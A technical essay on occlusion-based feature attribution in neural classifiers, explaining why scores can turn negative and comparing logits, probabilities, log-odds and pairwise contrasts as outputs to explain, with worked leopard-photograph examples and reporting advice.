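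The last layer of a typical network computes each class's logit as the dot product of the previous layer's features, h, with a weight vector for that class, usually plus a constant. The gradient for class k's weight vector is (p_k − y_k)h, so these gradients also add up to zero over the classes. Plain gradient descent moves every weight vector by the same multiple of its gradient, so the mean of the weight vectors stays the same.

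*Better Embeddings with Coupled Adam* (Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk, 2025) proves this for stochastic gradient descent, with or without momentum. *When and how epochwise double descent happens* (2021) reaches the same result for softmax at a high temperature. It also shows that the mean decays to zero with squared error instead of cross-entropy.

So training with cross-entropy leaves the mean weight vector at its initial value. Networks usually start with random weights centred on zero, and the mean of 1,000 independent random vectors is only about 3% as long as a typical one of them. *A Note on Knowledge Distillation Loss Function for Object Classification* (2021) reports mean logits for several ResNet image classifiers, averaged over 6,000 random seeds, all within about 0.025 of zero. This is weak evidence about any single network, because positive and negative means from different seeds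 cancel.

Weight decay is a common technique that shrinks every weight by a small proportion at each training step. The gradient never changes the mean weight vector, so nothing opposes this shrinking and the mean approaches zero. Once it reaches zero, the average of the logits over all classes is the same for every input. A positive logit effect then means that the feature raises the target relative to the average class.

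Weight decay would also undo Lerma and Lucas's alteration if their multiplier of 10 were an ordinary trainable weight. The loss has no gradient with respect to the multiplier, so weight decay would shrink it towards zero.

The running example does not have this property. Its mean logit is 1.67 with the fur and 1 without it, so the mean effect is 0.67. Relative to the average class, the fur's effect on leopard is 0.5 − 0.67 = −0.17, and there is no sign flip.

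That is mostly because the example has so few classes. Suppose the model had two more classes, both so improbable that they barely affect the softmax, and the fur left their logits unchanged. The mean effect would drop to 0.4, leopard's effect relative to the average class would be +0.1, and the occlusion score would still be about −0.116. If the model had a thousand classes and the fur affected only the leopard and jaguar logits, leopard's relative effect would be +0.498. So the sceptic can remove the sign flip in the three-class example by measuring effects relative to the average class, but the flip can easily remain in a model with many classes.

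### Why the average class is partly a convention

In *Regularization Paths for Generalized Linear Models via Coordinate Descent*, Friedman, Hastie and Tibshirani (2010) describe the same ambiguity in multinomial regression, also called multinomial logit. They give every class its own coefficients and note that the model is "not estimable without constraints", because subtracting the same vector from every class's coefficients leaves the probabilities unchanged.

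Friedman and colleagues resolve the ambiguity by penalising large coefficients. Many sets of coefficients give the same probabilities, and the fit selects the one with the smallest penalty. With a ridge penalty, which sums squares much as weight decay does, each predictor's coefficients have a mean of zero across the classes. With a lasso penalty, which sums absolute values, their median is zero. A mixture of the two puts the zero point at the mean, the median or somewhere between. Friedman and colleagues do not penalise the intercepts, so they centre them on their mean.

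If we treat the fur's effects of (0.5, 1.5, 0) as coefficients, ridge centring changes leopard's to −0.17 and lasso centring changes it to exactly 0. The predictions are identical, so we can't use them to decide which value is right. The average class is a natural zero point in the sense that a common training method leads to it, but that reflects the method rather than the evidence for leopard.

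### Drift in deep networks

The argument from training also assumes plain gradient descent and exact arithmetic, but modern networks are often trained without either. Most of the evidence comes from language models, where the classes are the tokens (words and word fragments) that the model can produce next.

Developers usually train language models with Adam, an optimiser that gives each weight its own step size based on its recent gradients. Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk show that these step sizes depend on how common a token is. The updates therefore no longer add up to zero, and the mean weight vector drifts. In their models of 125 to 760 million parameters, the length of the mean vector was 63% to 82% of the average length of the individual weight vectors. When they gave all tokens a shared step size, this fell to 1% to 3%.

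Weight decay does not always bring the mean back. Stollenwerk, Lokrantz and Hertzberg (2026), in *Output Embedding Centering for Stable LLM Pretraining*, point out that the mean logit is the dot product of the mean weight vector and the model's final hidden state, so if the mean vector is far from zero, the mean logit can vary from one input to the next. This is the kind of shift the sceptic has in mind. At high learning rates, they found that the mean logit diverged almost as badly with weight decay as without it. They prevented this by subtracting the mean vector from every token's vector after each training step, which leaves the probabilities, the loss and the gradients unchanged.

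In *Grokking or Glitching?*, Liu, Cao and colleagues (2026) describe how rounding can also cause drift. When the correct class's logit exceeds all the others by more than about 16, standard 32-bit arithmetic rounds that class's gradient to exactly zero, but the other gradients stay slightly above zero. The gradients no longer cancel, so the mean weight vector starts to move. In very long training runs without weight decay, even the correct class's logit can become strongly negative.

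Liu and colleagues also trained a 110-million-parameter language model without weight decay, and its mean logit reached 183 after 100,000 steps. The mean rose to 498 when they computed the loss more precisely, so rounding was not the cause. They think the mean grows because some tokens are far more common than others. If masking a word changed a mean logit of 183 by 1%, every token's logit effect would shift by about 1.8, more than any of the effects in the running example.

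The appeal to training is therefore most convincing for image classifiers with balanced classes, trained by stochastic gradient descent with weight decay, and least convincing for language models trained with Adam. None of these papers measures how much covering part of an input changes the mean logit, which is what matters for occlusion. Anyone with access to the logits can check this by averaging them over the classes with and without that part covered.

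### Reading logits as densities

Srinivas and Fleuret give a different reason to think that trained logits are not arbitrary. Gradient maps of ordinary networks often pick out sensible parts of a picture, which would be odd if logit gradients could take any form. Srinivas and Fleuret suggest treating the exponential of a logit as proportional to the joint probability of the picture and the class, so that softmax follows from Bayes' rule.

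On this interpretation, a logit effect describes how much more typical of a class a picture is with a feature than without it. An effect of +0.5 on leopard means that, among pictures of leopards, the photograph with the fur is exp(0.5) = 1.65 times as probable as the one without it. For jaguar the factor is 4.48. In this sense, the fur supports leopard but lowers leopard's probability, because it is even more typical of jaguars.

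However, training with cross-entropy does not force the logits to be accurate densities, and shifting all the logits equally would change the densities without changing the predictions. Srinivas and Fleuret tested their idea on CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes. Gradient maps improved when they added a training term that brought the implied densities closer to the data, and got worse when they pushed the densities away. The term also reduced accuracy from 78.0% to 72.2%. They conjecture that ordinary training unintentionally produces some of this agreement between the densities and the data. If they are right, logits do carry extra information, but it is about what each class looks like rather than how the model tells classes apart.

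### Choosing a baseline in statistics

Statisticians usually remove the ambiguity by fixing one class's logit at zero and measuring the others against it. In Rodríguez's employment data, where school is the baseline, the coefficient for being Black is +0.311 in the equation for work. If we use home as the baseline instead, we subtract its coefficient of 0.813, and the work coefficient becomes −0.502.

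The predictions are the same under both baselines, so the average probability of working is still 0.043 lower for Black men. Both signs are correct because each coefficient compares work with a different outcome. With education and experience held fixed, the positive coefficient means the ratio of work to school is 37% higher for Black men, and the negative one means the ratio of work to home is 39% lower.

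Paolino (2020), in *Predicted Probabilities and Inference with Multinomial Logit*, argues that researchers sometimes reach flawed conclusions by focusing on whether a coefficient is statistically significant, even though the coefficient depends on the baseline. He recommends using the predicted probabilities that match the research question.

Rodríguez's figures are associations and do not show what caused the differences between the groups. Occlusion does measure an effect, because the person running it changes the input while keeping the model fixed. In both cases, the analyst is equally free to choose the zero point.

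### Comparing the target with one rival at a time

Using a rival class as the baseline gives the pairwise contrast, which is the effect on the target logit minus the effect on the rival logit. A shift adds the same number to both effects, so it doesn't change the contrast. The contrast also equals the change in ln(p_t / p_r), which can be calculated from the probabilities without the logits. *Improving Context-Shift Robustness of Convolutional Networks via Context-Regularized Cross-Entropy* (2026) builds heat maps called ContrastiveCAMs from differences between classes for this reason.

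The table applies the zero points discussed so far to the spotted fur. Every row describes the same two sets of probabilities.

| Zero point | Effect on leopard | Effect on jaguar | Effect on sofa | Leopard minus jaguar | Leopard minus sofa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original logits | +0.5 | +1.5 | 0 | −1 | +0.5 |
| All logits lowered by 1 with the fur | −0.5 | +0.5 | −1 | −1 | +0.5 |
| Mean of the classes | −0.17 | +0.83 | −0.67 | −1 | +0.5 |
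| Median of the classes | 0 | +1 | −0.5 | −1 | +0.5 |
| Jaguar as baseline | −1 | 0 | −1.5 | −1 | +0.5 |

We can rewrite the exact condition for a negative score using only contrasts. Let d_r be the contrast with rival r, so that d_r = ξ_t − ξ_r. Dividing both sides of the earlier inequality by exp(ξ_t) gives

1 < Σ_r w_r exp(−d_r)

For the fur, the right side is 0.622 × exp(1) + 0.378 × exp(−0.5) = 1.92, so the score is negative. The weights come from the probabilities in the covered run, so the predictions determine everything in this condition. The sceptic is right that the predictions do not determine whether the fur "supports" leopard in the logit sense, but this objection does not apply to the negative score.

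The score is positive if all the contrasts are positive, and negative if they are all negative. The weights affect the sign only when the contrasts have mixed signs, as they do for the fur, which favours leopard over sofa by 0.5 and jaguar over leopard by 1. The fur's score is negative because jaguar is the more probable of the two rivals once the fur is covered, and the contrast with jaguar is also the larger one.

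An effect relative to the average class is the plain average of the same contrasts, with the target's contrast with itself counted as zero. For leopard it is (0 − 1 + 0.5) / 3 = −0.17. The occlusion score gives more weight to probable rivals. In the thousand-class version, the effect is +0.498 because the fur favours leopard over nearly every other class, but the occlusion score is negative because the fur favours the one rival with a serious chance of being chosen.

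Adding a feature with logit effects (0.5, 1.5, 1) to the same covered photograph, instead of the fur, would lower confidence in leopard from 0.821 to 0.665, a score of −0.156. Like the fur, this feature raises leopard's logit by 0.5, so both are weak positive contributors by Cai and colleagues' definition. But its contrasts are −1 with jaguar and −0.5 with sofa, so it favours every rival over leopard. The fur at least helps to tell a leopard from a sofa. The only evidence that this feature supports leopard is the 0.5 rise in leopard's logit, and shifting all three logits by the same amount could turn that rise into a fall without changing the probabilities.

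## Choosing which output to explain

Running the model with the fur visible and again with it covered gives at least seven defensible scores for the fur, five negative and two positive. Anyone who computes them all first can pick whichever sign they like, so it is better to choose a score before covering anything.

An occlusion score can use any output that is a single number. The table uses the same symbols as before, and r stands for the rival named in each contrast.

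| Output | Formula | Question it answers | Score for the fur | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit | z_t | How much does the fur change leopard's raw score? | +0.5 | Ignores the rivals and has no fixed zero |
| Probability | p_t | How much does it change confidence in leopard? | −0.116 | Barely moves near 0 and 1 |
| Log-probability | ln p_t | By what factor does it change that confidence? | −0.152 | Barely moves near 1 |
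| Log-odds | ln[p_t / (1 − p_t)] | By what factor does it change the odds of leopard against all rivals together? | −0.653 | Grows without limit near 0 and 1 |
| Contrast with jaguar | z_t − z_r | Does it favour leopard over jaguar? | −1.0 | Ignores sofa |
| Contrast with sofa | z_t − z_r | Does it favour leopard over sofa? | +0.5 | Ignores jaguar |
| Logit minus class average | z_t − (z_1 + … + z_C) / C | Does it favour leopard over the average class? | −0.167 | Counts improbable classes as much as probable ones |

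The sizes of these scores are not comparable because their units differ. The probability score is a fall of 11.6 percentage points. Exponentiating the log-probability, log-odds and contrast scores gives ratios. Showing the fur multiplies the probability of leopard by 0.86, the odds of leopard by 0.52, and the ratio of leopard's probability to jaguar's by 0.37.

Probability, log-probability and log-odds always give a single removal the same sign, because all three rise and fall together. They also rank the patches of one photograph in the same order, from most positive to most negative, because every patch is compared with the same intact photograph. The choice among them affects the sizes of scores, comparisons between photographs, and any method that averages several removals.

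### When the class average and the probability disagree

Subtracting the class average from the predicted class's logit accounts for the rival classes and removes any shift common to all the logits, but the resulting score can have the opposite sign to the probability score. In the finely balanced case from earlier, the logits go from (2.5, −1.5, 0) without a feature to (3, 0, 0) with it. The logit effects are the same as the fur's, so the class-average score is again −0.167, but the probability score is +0.0007. The signs differ because the class average weights jaguar and sofa equally, although jaguar has only 18% of the non-leopard probability once the feature is removed.

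The disagreement can be much larger than a score of +0.0007 suggests. If jaguar's logit started at −4.5 instead of −1.5, the same three logit effects would raise confidence in leopard from 0.923 to 0.950 and its log-odds by 0.46. The class-average score would still be −0.167. Its negative sign would mark the feature as evidence against leopard because of jaguar, a class the model had almost ruled out.

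### Saturation and the case for logits

People who explain logits rather than probabilities usually cite saturation first. When a model is confident, even a large change in its logits hardly changes the probability. *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (Delaunay, 2026) gives an example in which two redundant cues support a prediction. Removing one lowers the log-odds from 4.5 to 2.8, but the probability only falls from 0.989 to 0.943. A heat map of changes in probability would show both cues as faint, even though the prediction rests on them.

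Changes in logits are also easier to add up than changes in confidence. Suppose two patches each raise leopard's logit by 2 and affect nothing else, taking it from 0 to 4 while two rivals stay at 0. Covering either patch alone lowers confidence by 0.178. Those two drops sum to 0.355, but covering both patches lowers confidence by 0.631. The logit falls by 2 when either patch is covered and by 4 when both are, so its changes add up exactly. This holds only if the patches don't interact inside the network, and in a deep network they often do.

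Explaining logits is also a long-standing practice. Lerma and Lucas note that the original description of Grad-CAM, the heat-map method they used on the altered VGG19, takes gradients of the scores before softmax. Logits are still a common choice for language models. *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (2026), which assigns credit to a model's internal components, explains logits because the gradient through softmax vanishes when the model gives one next token a probability close to 1. It leaves attributing probabilities to future work.

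Whether to explain the logit or the probability also depends on what we want to know. *Visualizing Deep Neural Network Decisions* (Zintgraf et al., 2017) compares both kinds of map for an elephant photograph whose three most probable classes are all types of elephant. The three logit maps look alike because the same features identify every type. The probability maps differ, and show that the network used the ears to tell the types apart. Logit maps are better for finding out what the network treats as elephant-like, and probability maps for finding out why it chose one type of elephant over another.

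The main objection is that a raw logit has no fixed zero. A second problem is that logits saturate too. *Investigating Saturation Effects in Integrated Gradients* (Miglani, Kokhlikyan and colleagues, 2020) examines a method that adds up gradients along a straight path from a blank image to the real one. In the image classifier Inception-v3, the target's logit made 90% of its total rise in the first 28% of the path, on average. Attributions from the flat remainder were still about 2.5 times as large as those from the steep part.

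Attributions from the flat part of the path also ranked pixels less well. Miglani and colleagues removed the highest-ranked and lowest-ranked pixels in turn and measured the gap between the two resulting curves, where a larger gap means a better ranking. The steep part scored 0.284, the flat part 0.157 and the full path 0.249. All of these attributions were for logits. Explaining the softmax probability instead introduces the factor p(1 − p), which is small when the prediction is confident and can reduce the noise from the flat part. The squashing that people criticise in probabilities can therefore sometimes help this method.

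Occlusion uses no gradients, so it avoids gradient noise, but it can still run into a flat logit. If either of two cues is enough for the network, covering one leaves the logit almost unchanged, and no choice of final output recovers the lost effect.

### The case for probabilities

Lerma and Lucas say a classifier's real output can be seen as either the logits, with softmax as a user-friendly way to display them, or the probabilities, with the logits as an intermediate step. They favour the probabilities because of how classifiers are trained. To be consistent, someone who treats the logits as the real output would need a loss function with target values for the logits. But the usual loss functions that accept logits apply softmax internally, so they train the probabilities.

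Their mathematical argument concerns the cross-entropy loss, which is −ln p_t when t is the correct class. This loss depends only on p_t, so the gradient of p_t captures a feature's full effect on the loss. The gradient of the logit of t does not, because the loss also depends, through p_t, on all the other logits. In the running example, if the photograph really shows a leopard, the loss is 0.349 with the fur and 0.197 without it. The fur raises the loss by 0.152 even though it also raises the leopard logit.

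I find this convincing as an argument against the single logit, but less so as an argument for probability in particular. The 0.152 is the log-probability score with its sign reversed, so the reasoning supports log-probability at least as well. Lerma and Lucas suggest log-probability as a third option, and in their preliminary tests on gradient methods its maps mostly looked the same as those for probability. The argument also assumes that the model is right. When it predicts the wrong class, the loss depends on the probability of the correct class, not of the class we are explaining. Lerma and Lucas also make an exception for methods such as Grad-CAM, which may do better with logits because the probability's gradients vanish near saturation.

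*Every Component Is a Lookup* (2026) also uses probability when it tests attributions for language models. The test changes tokens one after another and records what happens to the predicted word. The original test records the word's logit, but the paper records its probability, which stays the same when every logit in the vocabulary shifts by the same amount. The paper also warns about methods whose credits must add up to the output. GPT-2's raw logit for the target word is around −100, so such a method would mostly explain an arbitrary offset.

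Probabilities are also what users mostly see and act on, but explaining them has the drawback shown in the saturation example. *How a squashing function can effect feature importance*, a page in the documentation of the SHAP attribution library, explains that choosing probability means treating a move from 98% to 99.99% as less important than one from 50% to 60%. In log-odds, the first move is 5.3 and the second is 0.4. Whether probability's smaller weight on the first move is a defect depends on whether we care about the evidence or the percentage.

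### Log-odds as a middle way

Log-odds keep the sign of the probability score and undo most of the squashing. They can be calculated from the target's probability alone, without access to the logits. Zintgraf and colleagues used them for an occlusion-style method in 2017, under the name "weight of evidence" and with logarithms to base 2. On that scale, the fur scores −0.94 bits.

Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, offer recent evidence that the squashing does harm. They study a related problem: finding the training documents that taught a language model a particular fact. Standard methods compare gradients of the cross-entropy loss, and so of each token's log-probability. Differentiating the two outputs gives

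∂ ln p = ∂p / p

∂ ln[p / (1 − p)] = ∂p / p + ∂p / (1 − p) = ∂p / [p(1 − p)]

and therefore

∂ ln p = (1 − p) × ∂ ln[p / (1 − p)]

The gradients of the log-probability and the log-odds point the same way, but the log-probability gradient shrinks as the model becomes more certain. At a probability of 0.99, it is only 1% as large as the log-odds gradient. A token that states the fact, and that the model has learned well, therefore counts for almost nothing compared with tokens that are hard for the model to predict.

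Yu and colleagues fine-tuned a model on invented facts, so they knew which documents were responsible. In one example, switching to log-odds moved a responsible document from 1,499th place out of 1,500 to 12th. In one setting, with a simple gradient method, the switch raised the share of responsible documents found from 0.01 to 0.35. The share reached 1.00 when they also kept only each document's ten highest-scoring tokens. On an existing benchmark, they retrained the model without the top-ranked documents. For the TRAK method, switching to log-odds increased the resulting drop in factual accuracy from 8% to 40%.

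This is strong evidence about how to weight tokens of different confidence before adding them, but weaker evidence about occlusion maps, where the intact input's confidence is the same for every patch.

Delaunay tested a method closer to occlusion, with mixed results. The study used models that return probabilities for a fixed set of answers rather than generate text. It applied KernelSHAP, which estimates each word's Shapley value by removing many combinations of words, to both the probabilities and the log-odds. On natural text, using log-odds brought no consistent benefit. On planted rules with known answers, the log-odds explanations were better at recovering pairs of cues when either cue was enough, but worse when the rule needed both.

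Log-odds go to negative infinity as the probability approaches 0 and to infinity as it approaches 1, so software has to cap them. Delaunay limited probabilities to between 0.0001 and 0.9999, which keeps the log-odds between about -9.2 and 9.2. If covering a patch lowered the log-odds from 12 to 10, both values would be capped at 9.2 and the patch's score would be zero.

The other problem is that, with more than two classes, log-odds do not add up even when the logits do. Suppose the leopard photograph had two identical patches of fur. Covering either one changes the logits from (3, 2, 0) to (2.5, 0.5, 0), and covering both changes them to (2, −1, 0). Each patch scores −0.653 in log-odds, but the pair scores −0.814 rather than −1.306, because the jaguar logit has less effect on the log-odds once one patch is covered. The contrast with jaguar does add up, at −1 for each patch and −2 for the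 pair.

### Benchmarks point in different directions

Experiments might help settle which output to explain. In *Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attribution Methods*, Yang, Akhtar and colleagues (2024) introduced BackX, a benchmark meant to test attribution methods against a known right answer. They trained image classifiers to predict a chosen class whenever a picture contained a planted trigger. A good heat map for that class should highlight the trigger. To test a map, they replaced the pixels it ranked highest with pixels from the clean picture and checked whether the model still predicted the chosen class. They also measured how much of the trigger the map highlighted.

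Methods in the Grad-CAM family did better when they explained probabilities, while methods that add up gradients along a path did better with logits. Results for plain gradient methods fluctuated, although logits helped them locate the trigger. This pattern held whether Yang and colleagues measured the recovery of the prediction in logits or in probabilities, so it does not seem to come from scoring each map in its own units.

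The differences were smaller on datasets with more classes, which Yang and colleagues attribute to softmax spreading probability over more categories. I doubt this is the whole explanation. The datasets also differ in other ways, such as image size, and the sign condition depends on how much probability the rival classes hold, not on how many there are.

*Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) found the opposite for a path-based method. Switching from probability to logit made its maps worse in all nine combinations of three datasets and three classifiers, lowering the evaluation score by 0.129 on average. That score is based on replacing pixels in natural images, whereas BackX uses a planted trigger, so each result may be correct for its own test.

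These experiments show that the choice of output can change how good a method looks, so it is unfair to compare one method applied to logits with another applied to probabilities. They provide little evidence about sign flips, because Yang and colleagues left occlusion out of their comparison, and a trigger planted to produce one class is unlike fur that two classes share.

### Averages over many removals

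With a single sigmoid output, covering a feature once cannot give log-odds and probability different signs. This guarantee disappears when a method averages over several removals, as Shapley values do. For two features, the Shapley value of the first is the average of its effect without the second and its effect with the second:

φ_1 = ½ {[v(first) − v(neither)] + [v(both) − v(second)]}

where v is the output when only the named features are present. Take an invented model with these outputs:

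| Features present | Log-odds | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 4 | 0.982 |
| First only | 7 | 0.999 |
| Second only | 0 | 0.500 |
| Both | −2 | 0.119 |

In log-odds, the first feature adds 3 on its own and subtracts 2 when the second is present, so its Shapley value is (3 − 2) / 2 = +0.5. In probability, it adds 0.017 on its own and subtracts 0.381 when the second is present, so its Shapley value is −0.18. Each individual effect has the same sign on both scales, but the averages have opposite signs because the rise of 3 happens where the sigmoid is nearly flat and the fall of 2 happens where it is steep.

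The features in this example interact, since the first one helps on its own but hurts when other features are present. Kumar and Chandran (2021), in *Is Shapley Explanation for a model unique?*, show that the signs can differ even without an interaction. Their model's log-odds are the sum of a constant and two independent features, and they treat a missing feature as unknown by averaging over its possible values. Learning a feature's value then shifts the expected log-odds and reduces the uncertainty about them. When the constant is positive, less uncertainty raises the expected probability, because the sigmoid flattens out at the top.

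A feature slightly below its average therefore lowers the log-odds but can still raise the probability. For example, suppose the constant is 1, the two features have standard deviations of 2 and 1, and the second feature is at its average. If the first feature is 0.1 below its average, I get a Shapley value for it of −0.1 in log-odds and about +0.05 in probability. Kumar and Chandran find that switching between these outputs can also change which feature is most important, and that the results for a third output, the yes-or-no decision, can disagree with both. In an example from SHAP's documentation, the order of two features reverses, with one having 12 times the Shapley value of the other in log-odds (−6.0 against −0.5) but only about a quarter of it in probability (−0.027 against −0.113).

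In ordinary occlusion maps, the sign of a pixel's score can also depend on whether the output is log-odds or probability if the software averages overlapping windows, as Captum does. Suppose the intact picture has log-odds of 2. Covering one window changes the log-odds to 0, and covering a second, overlapping window instead changes them to 5. A pixel in both windows gets an average score of (2 − 3) / 2 = −0.5 in log-odds, but (0.381 − 0.113) / 2 = +0.13 in probability.

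### Picking an output and reporting it

Researchers have not agreed on a standard output to explain. In *Where to Predict in Retinal OCT?*, Feng, Lau and Thakoor (2026) removed features of eye scans and recorded the change in the glaucoma logit. With this kind of classifier, the score's sign can flip only if healthy eyes have a separate logit.

In *Growing a Neural Network in Breadth, Depth, and Time*, Butkus, Gupta and Kriegeskorte (2026) perturbed small windows of each picture and recorded the drop in the correct class's probability. Their network predicts at each of several time steps and mixes the resulting probabilities, so its final answer has no single set of logits to explain.

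No output suits every purpose, but most purposes point to one:

- If someone will act on the model's confidence, for example by accepting only identifications above 0.8, use the probability.
- To compare evidence between inputs that the model is more and less sure of, or to explain a very confident prediction, use log-odds.
- To explain a training loss or the probability of a whole sentence, use log-probability, which adds up over the words of the sentence.
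- If the question is why the model chose leopard and not jaguar, use the contrast with jaguar. The rival has to be named in advance, because the fur's sign depends on it.
- To study what the network responds to when it computes a class's score, use the logit, and check whether the average logit over all classes moved as well.
- Use the class average only when every class deserves equal weight, which is rare in a model with hundreds of them.

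Readers need to know which output was explained. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) proposes a ten-item checklist for attribution studies, and the first item is the exact number explained, such as a logit, a probability or a loss. The paper's two worked examples show why this is needed, since one explains a probability of default on a loan and the other explains a logit before softmax. When two methods disagree, Sarpong and Commey also advise checking first that both explain the same output.

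The checklist also includes the replacement value and any changes made to the scores before display. Such changes matter particularly for negative scores. For one analysis, Butkus and colleagues shifted their maps so that no value was below zero. This was reasonable for measuring how spread out the maps were, but readers could no longer tell which regions had lowered the probability. For an occlusion map, I would add the target class, the order of subtraction, any temperature applied to the logits, and whether the software averaged overlapping windows.

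It also helps to publish the model's outputs for the intact input and for any covered version the text discusses. Readers can calculate all seven scores in the first table from the logits of both runs, or all but the plain logit from the class probabilities.

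## Finding out why a particular score is negative

An occlusion map of the leopard photograph might show three negative patches, all on the animal. Patch A is the spotted fur from the running example, and B and C are new. Covering any of them with grey raises the model's confidence in leopard above the 0.705 it has for the intact photograph.

| Patch and replacement | Logits with the patch covered | Score | Contrast with jaguar | Contrast with sofa |
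|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, grey | (2.5, 0.5, 0) | −0.116 | −1 | +0.5 |
| B, grey | (3.4, 2, 0) | −0.076 | −0.4 | −0.4 |
| C, grey | (3.3, 2, 0) | −0.058 | −0.3 | −0.3 |
| C, blur | (2.7, 2, 0) | +0.066 | +0.3 | +0.3 |

On a heat map, A and B would be similar shades of blue. But A favours leopard over sofa and jaguar over leopard, while B favours both rivals over leopard. C looks like a weaker version of B when it is replaced with a grey square, but its score is positive when it is replaced with a blurred copy of itself. For A and B, suppose that blur gives the same logits as grey.

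A few extra runs of the model can separate these cases:

1. Save the logits of every class, with the feature present and with it covered.
2. Compute the contrast with every rival, and find the rival that gains most on the target when the feature is present.
3. Repeat with other replacement values and patch sizes, and cover a region of the same size elsewhere as a control.
4. Cover the feature together with anything that might carry the same information.

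Contrasts with mixed signs suggest evidence shared with a rival, as in A, while contrasts that are all negative suggest evidence against the target, as in B. Both readings are provisional until the last two steps are done, because a poor replacement or a duplicate elsewhere in the picture can produce either pattern.

### Finding the rival that gains

Contrasts are a safer guide than the change in leopard's logit, because a shift shared by all the logits alters that change but not the contrasts. But the most negative contrast doesn't always identify the rival class responsible for the negative score, because in a model with a thousand classes it may belong to a class with almost no probability.

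A better measure is the rival's probability divided by the target's, p_r / p_t. These ratios add up to (1 − p_t) / p_t, the odds against the target, so the change in each ratio is that rival's contribution to the change in the odds. For A, uncovering the fur raises the jaguar ratio from 0.135 to 0.368 and lowers the sofa ratio from 0.082 to 0.050. The negative score is therefore due entirely to jaguar, and sofa slightly offsets it.

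For B, both ratios rise by 49%, so neither rival in particular explains the negative score. Jaguar still contributes 0.121 of the 0.138 rise in the odds, but only because it was already the more probable of the two.

Cai and colleagues give examples of shared evidence in handwritten digits. The negatively scored pixels of a 7 form a 1 in one example, and those of a 9 form a 4 in another. They call such features secondary evidence, meaning that they are informative about the target class but more informative about another class. Their maps come from integrated gradients rather than occlusion. Integrated gradients adds up gradients along a path from a blank image.

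The number of classes limits what we can learn from the contrasts. A two-class softmax has only one contrast, and it is negative whenever the score is, so shared evidence and evidence against the target look the same. With a thousand classes, nearly every patch will have contrasts of both signs, so it makes sense to look only at the rival classes that hold most of the non-target probability.

### Comparing a patch with its replacement

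For a small change to a single input value, the occlusion score is roughly the gradient of the output times (original value − replacement value). Its sign therefore depends on whether the replacement is higher or lower than the original.

*Guidelines For The Choice Of The Baseline in XAI Attribution Methods* (2025) discusses a classifier that separates healthy people from Alzheimer's patients using the volume of the hippocampus, a part of the brain. Suppose the logit for "healthy" rises by 1 per millilitre and someone's hippocampus measures 3 ml. Replacing this value with 2.5 ml gives an attribution score of +0.5, and replacing it with 3.5 ml gives −0.5. Both scores are correct, but the first compares this person with someone who has a smaller hippocampus and the second with someone who has a larger one.

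Patch C behaves the same way. Leopard's logit is 3 with the original patch, falls to 2.7 with the blurred copy and rises to 3.3 with the grey square. Since a plain grey square should not be evidence for leopard at all, the grey replacement is the likely cause of the negative score.

Blurring a patch leaves some of the feature in place, so a score based on blur may understate what the patch contributes. Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022), in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, could still roughly tell what a photograph showed after blurring all of it.

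A replacement can also be too similar to the original. *Attribution Through the Decoder* (2026) applies integrated gradients to images with a blacked-out background. With a black reference image, about 90% of the pixels get an attribution of exactly zero because they already match the reference. Similarly, covering a leopard's black spots with black would give them a score near zero, however much the model relied on them.

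### Missingness bias

Jain and colleagues use the term missingness bias for the distortion that a replacement introduces into a model's predictions. They measured it by removing patches of 16 × 16 pixels from 10,000 ImageNet photographs. They painted the patches black for ResNet-50, a convolutional network, and left them out for ViT-S, a vision transformer, which allows this because it processes an image as a set of patches.

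As Jain and colleagues blacked out more of the image, ResNet-50's predictions shifted towards a few unrelated classes, such as maze, crossword puzzle and carton. The predictions changed quickly even when the least salient patches were removed first. By the time a quarter of the image was black, most of the changed predictions were unrelated to the picture. ViT-S tended to keep its original prediction or switch to a related class.

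For ResNet-50, filling patches with the dataset's mean colour or random colours gave much the same results as black, while blur reduced the bias without removing it. The bias appeared with patches from 14 to 56 pixels wide, though it was weaker for the very large ones.

Jain and colleagues also tested LIME with eight replacement colours for the hidden regions. LIME hides many combinations of regions and fits a linear model to the resulting logits. For ResNet-50, the top-ranked regions agreed across colours hardly more than random rankings would.

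This is strong evidence about methods that hide much of an image at once, but weaker evidence about occlusion. A single patch of this size is one of 196 in a standard image and covers about 0.5% of it. The study did not measure how often the sign of a single patch's score depends on the colour.

A replacement produces a false negative score only when it pushes the model towards the target class. For example, black squares that push a model towards "crossword puzzle" lower its confidence in "leopard", which makes the leopard scores too high. If the photograph showed a crossword puzzle, the same squares would make the scores for that class too low, and perhaps negative across the whole image.

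In medicine, masking may shift a prediction towards "healthy". *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (Sridhar, Xue and Wong, 2026) shows a brain scan that a vision transformer correctly labelled "tumor". Blacking out irrelevant parts of the scan changed the label to "healthy", although the tumour was still visible. If blacking out single irrelevant patches had the same effect on a smaller scale, those patches would get negative scores in a map explaining "healthy" and positive scores in a map explaining "tumor".

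A control region helps to detect whether the fill itself is affecting the score. *Ablation-Corrected Evaluation of Attribution Maps in Echocardiographic Ejection-Fraction Models* (2026) uses one with models that estimate, from ultrasound videos, what fraction of its blood the heart pumps out per beat. Because a black patch in an ultrasound image is itself a signal, the study fills the hidden region with pixels sampled from elsewhere in the scan and measures how much the model's estimate changes. It then does the same with another region of equal area and subtracts the size of the second change from the size of the first.

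To check the sign of a region's score, we would subtract the signed score of a control region of equal area. If covering background with grey gave a score of −0.05, subtracting it from C's −0.058 would leave −0.008. The control region has to be irrelevant to the class, or the subtraction will remove a real effect.

### Which replacements to try

No replacement value is generally neutral. *On the notion of missingness for path attribution explainability methods* (2025) found that the results of removal tests on medical images changed with the replacement value, and that no clear criterion identified a reliable one. It concluded that these tests did not meaningfully measure attribution quality in that setting.

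Testing several similar replacements may reveal little more than testing one. *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (2026) compares twelve reference images using a deletion score, which tracks the output as the highest-ranked pixels are removed. On EVA-02, a vision transformer, the scores for black, white, a random colour and the mean and median colours were all between 0.536 and 0.539, while a reference made by shuffling windows of the image scored 0.659. These results are averages for integrated gradients, and the effects varied between networks, so they do not predict the effect on a single patch. They suggest trying different kinds of replacement, such as a plain colour, a blur and texture from elsewhere in the picture.

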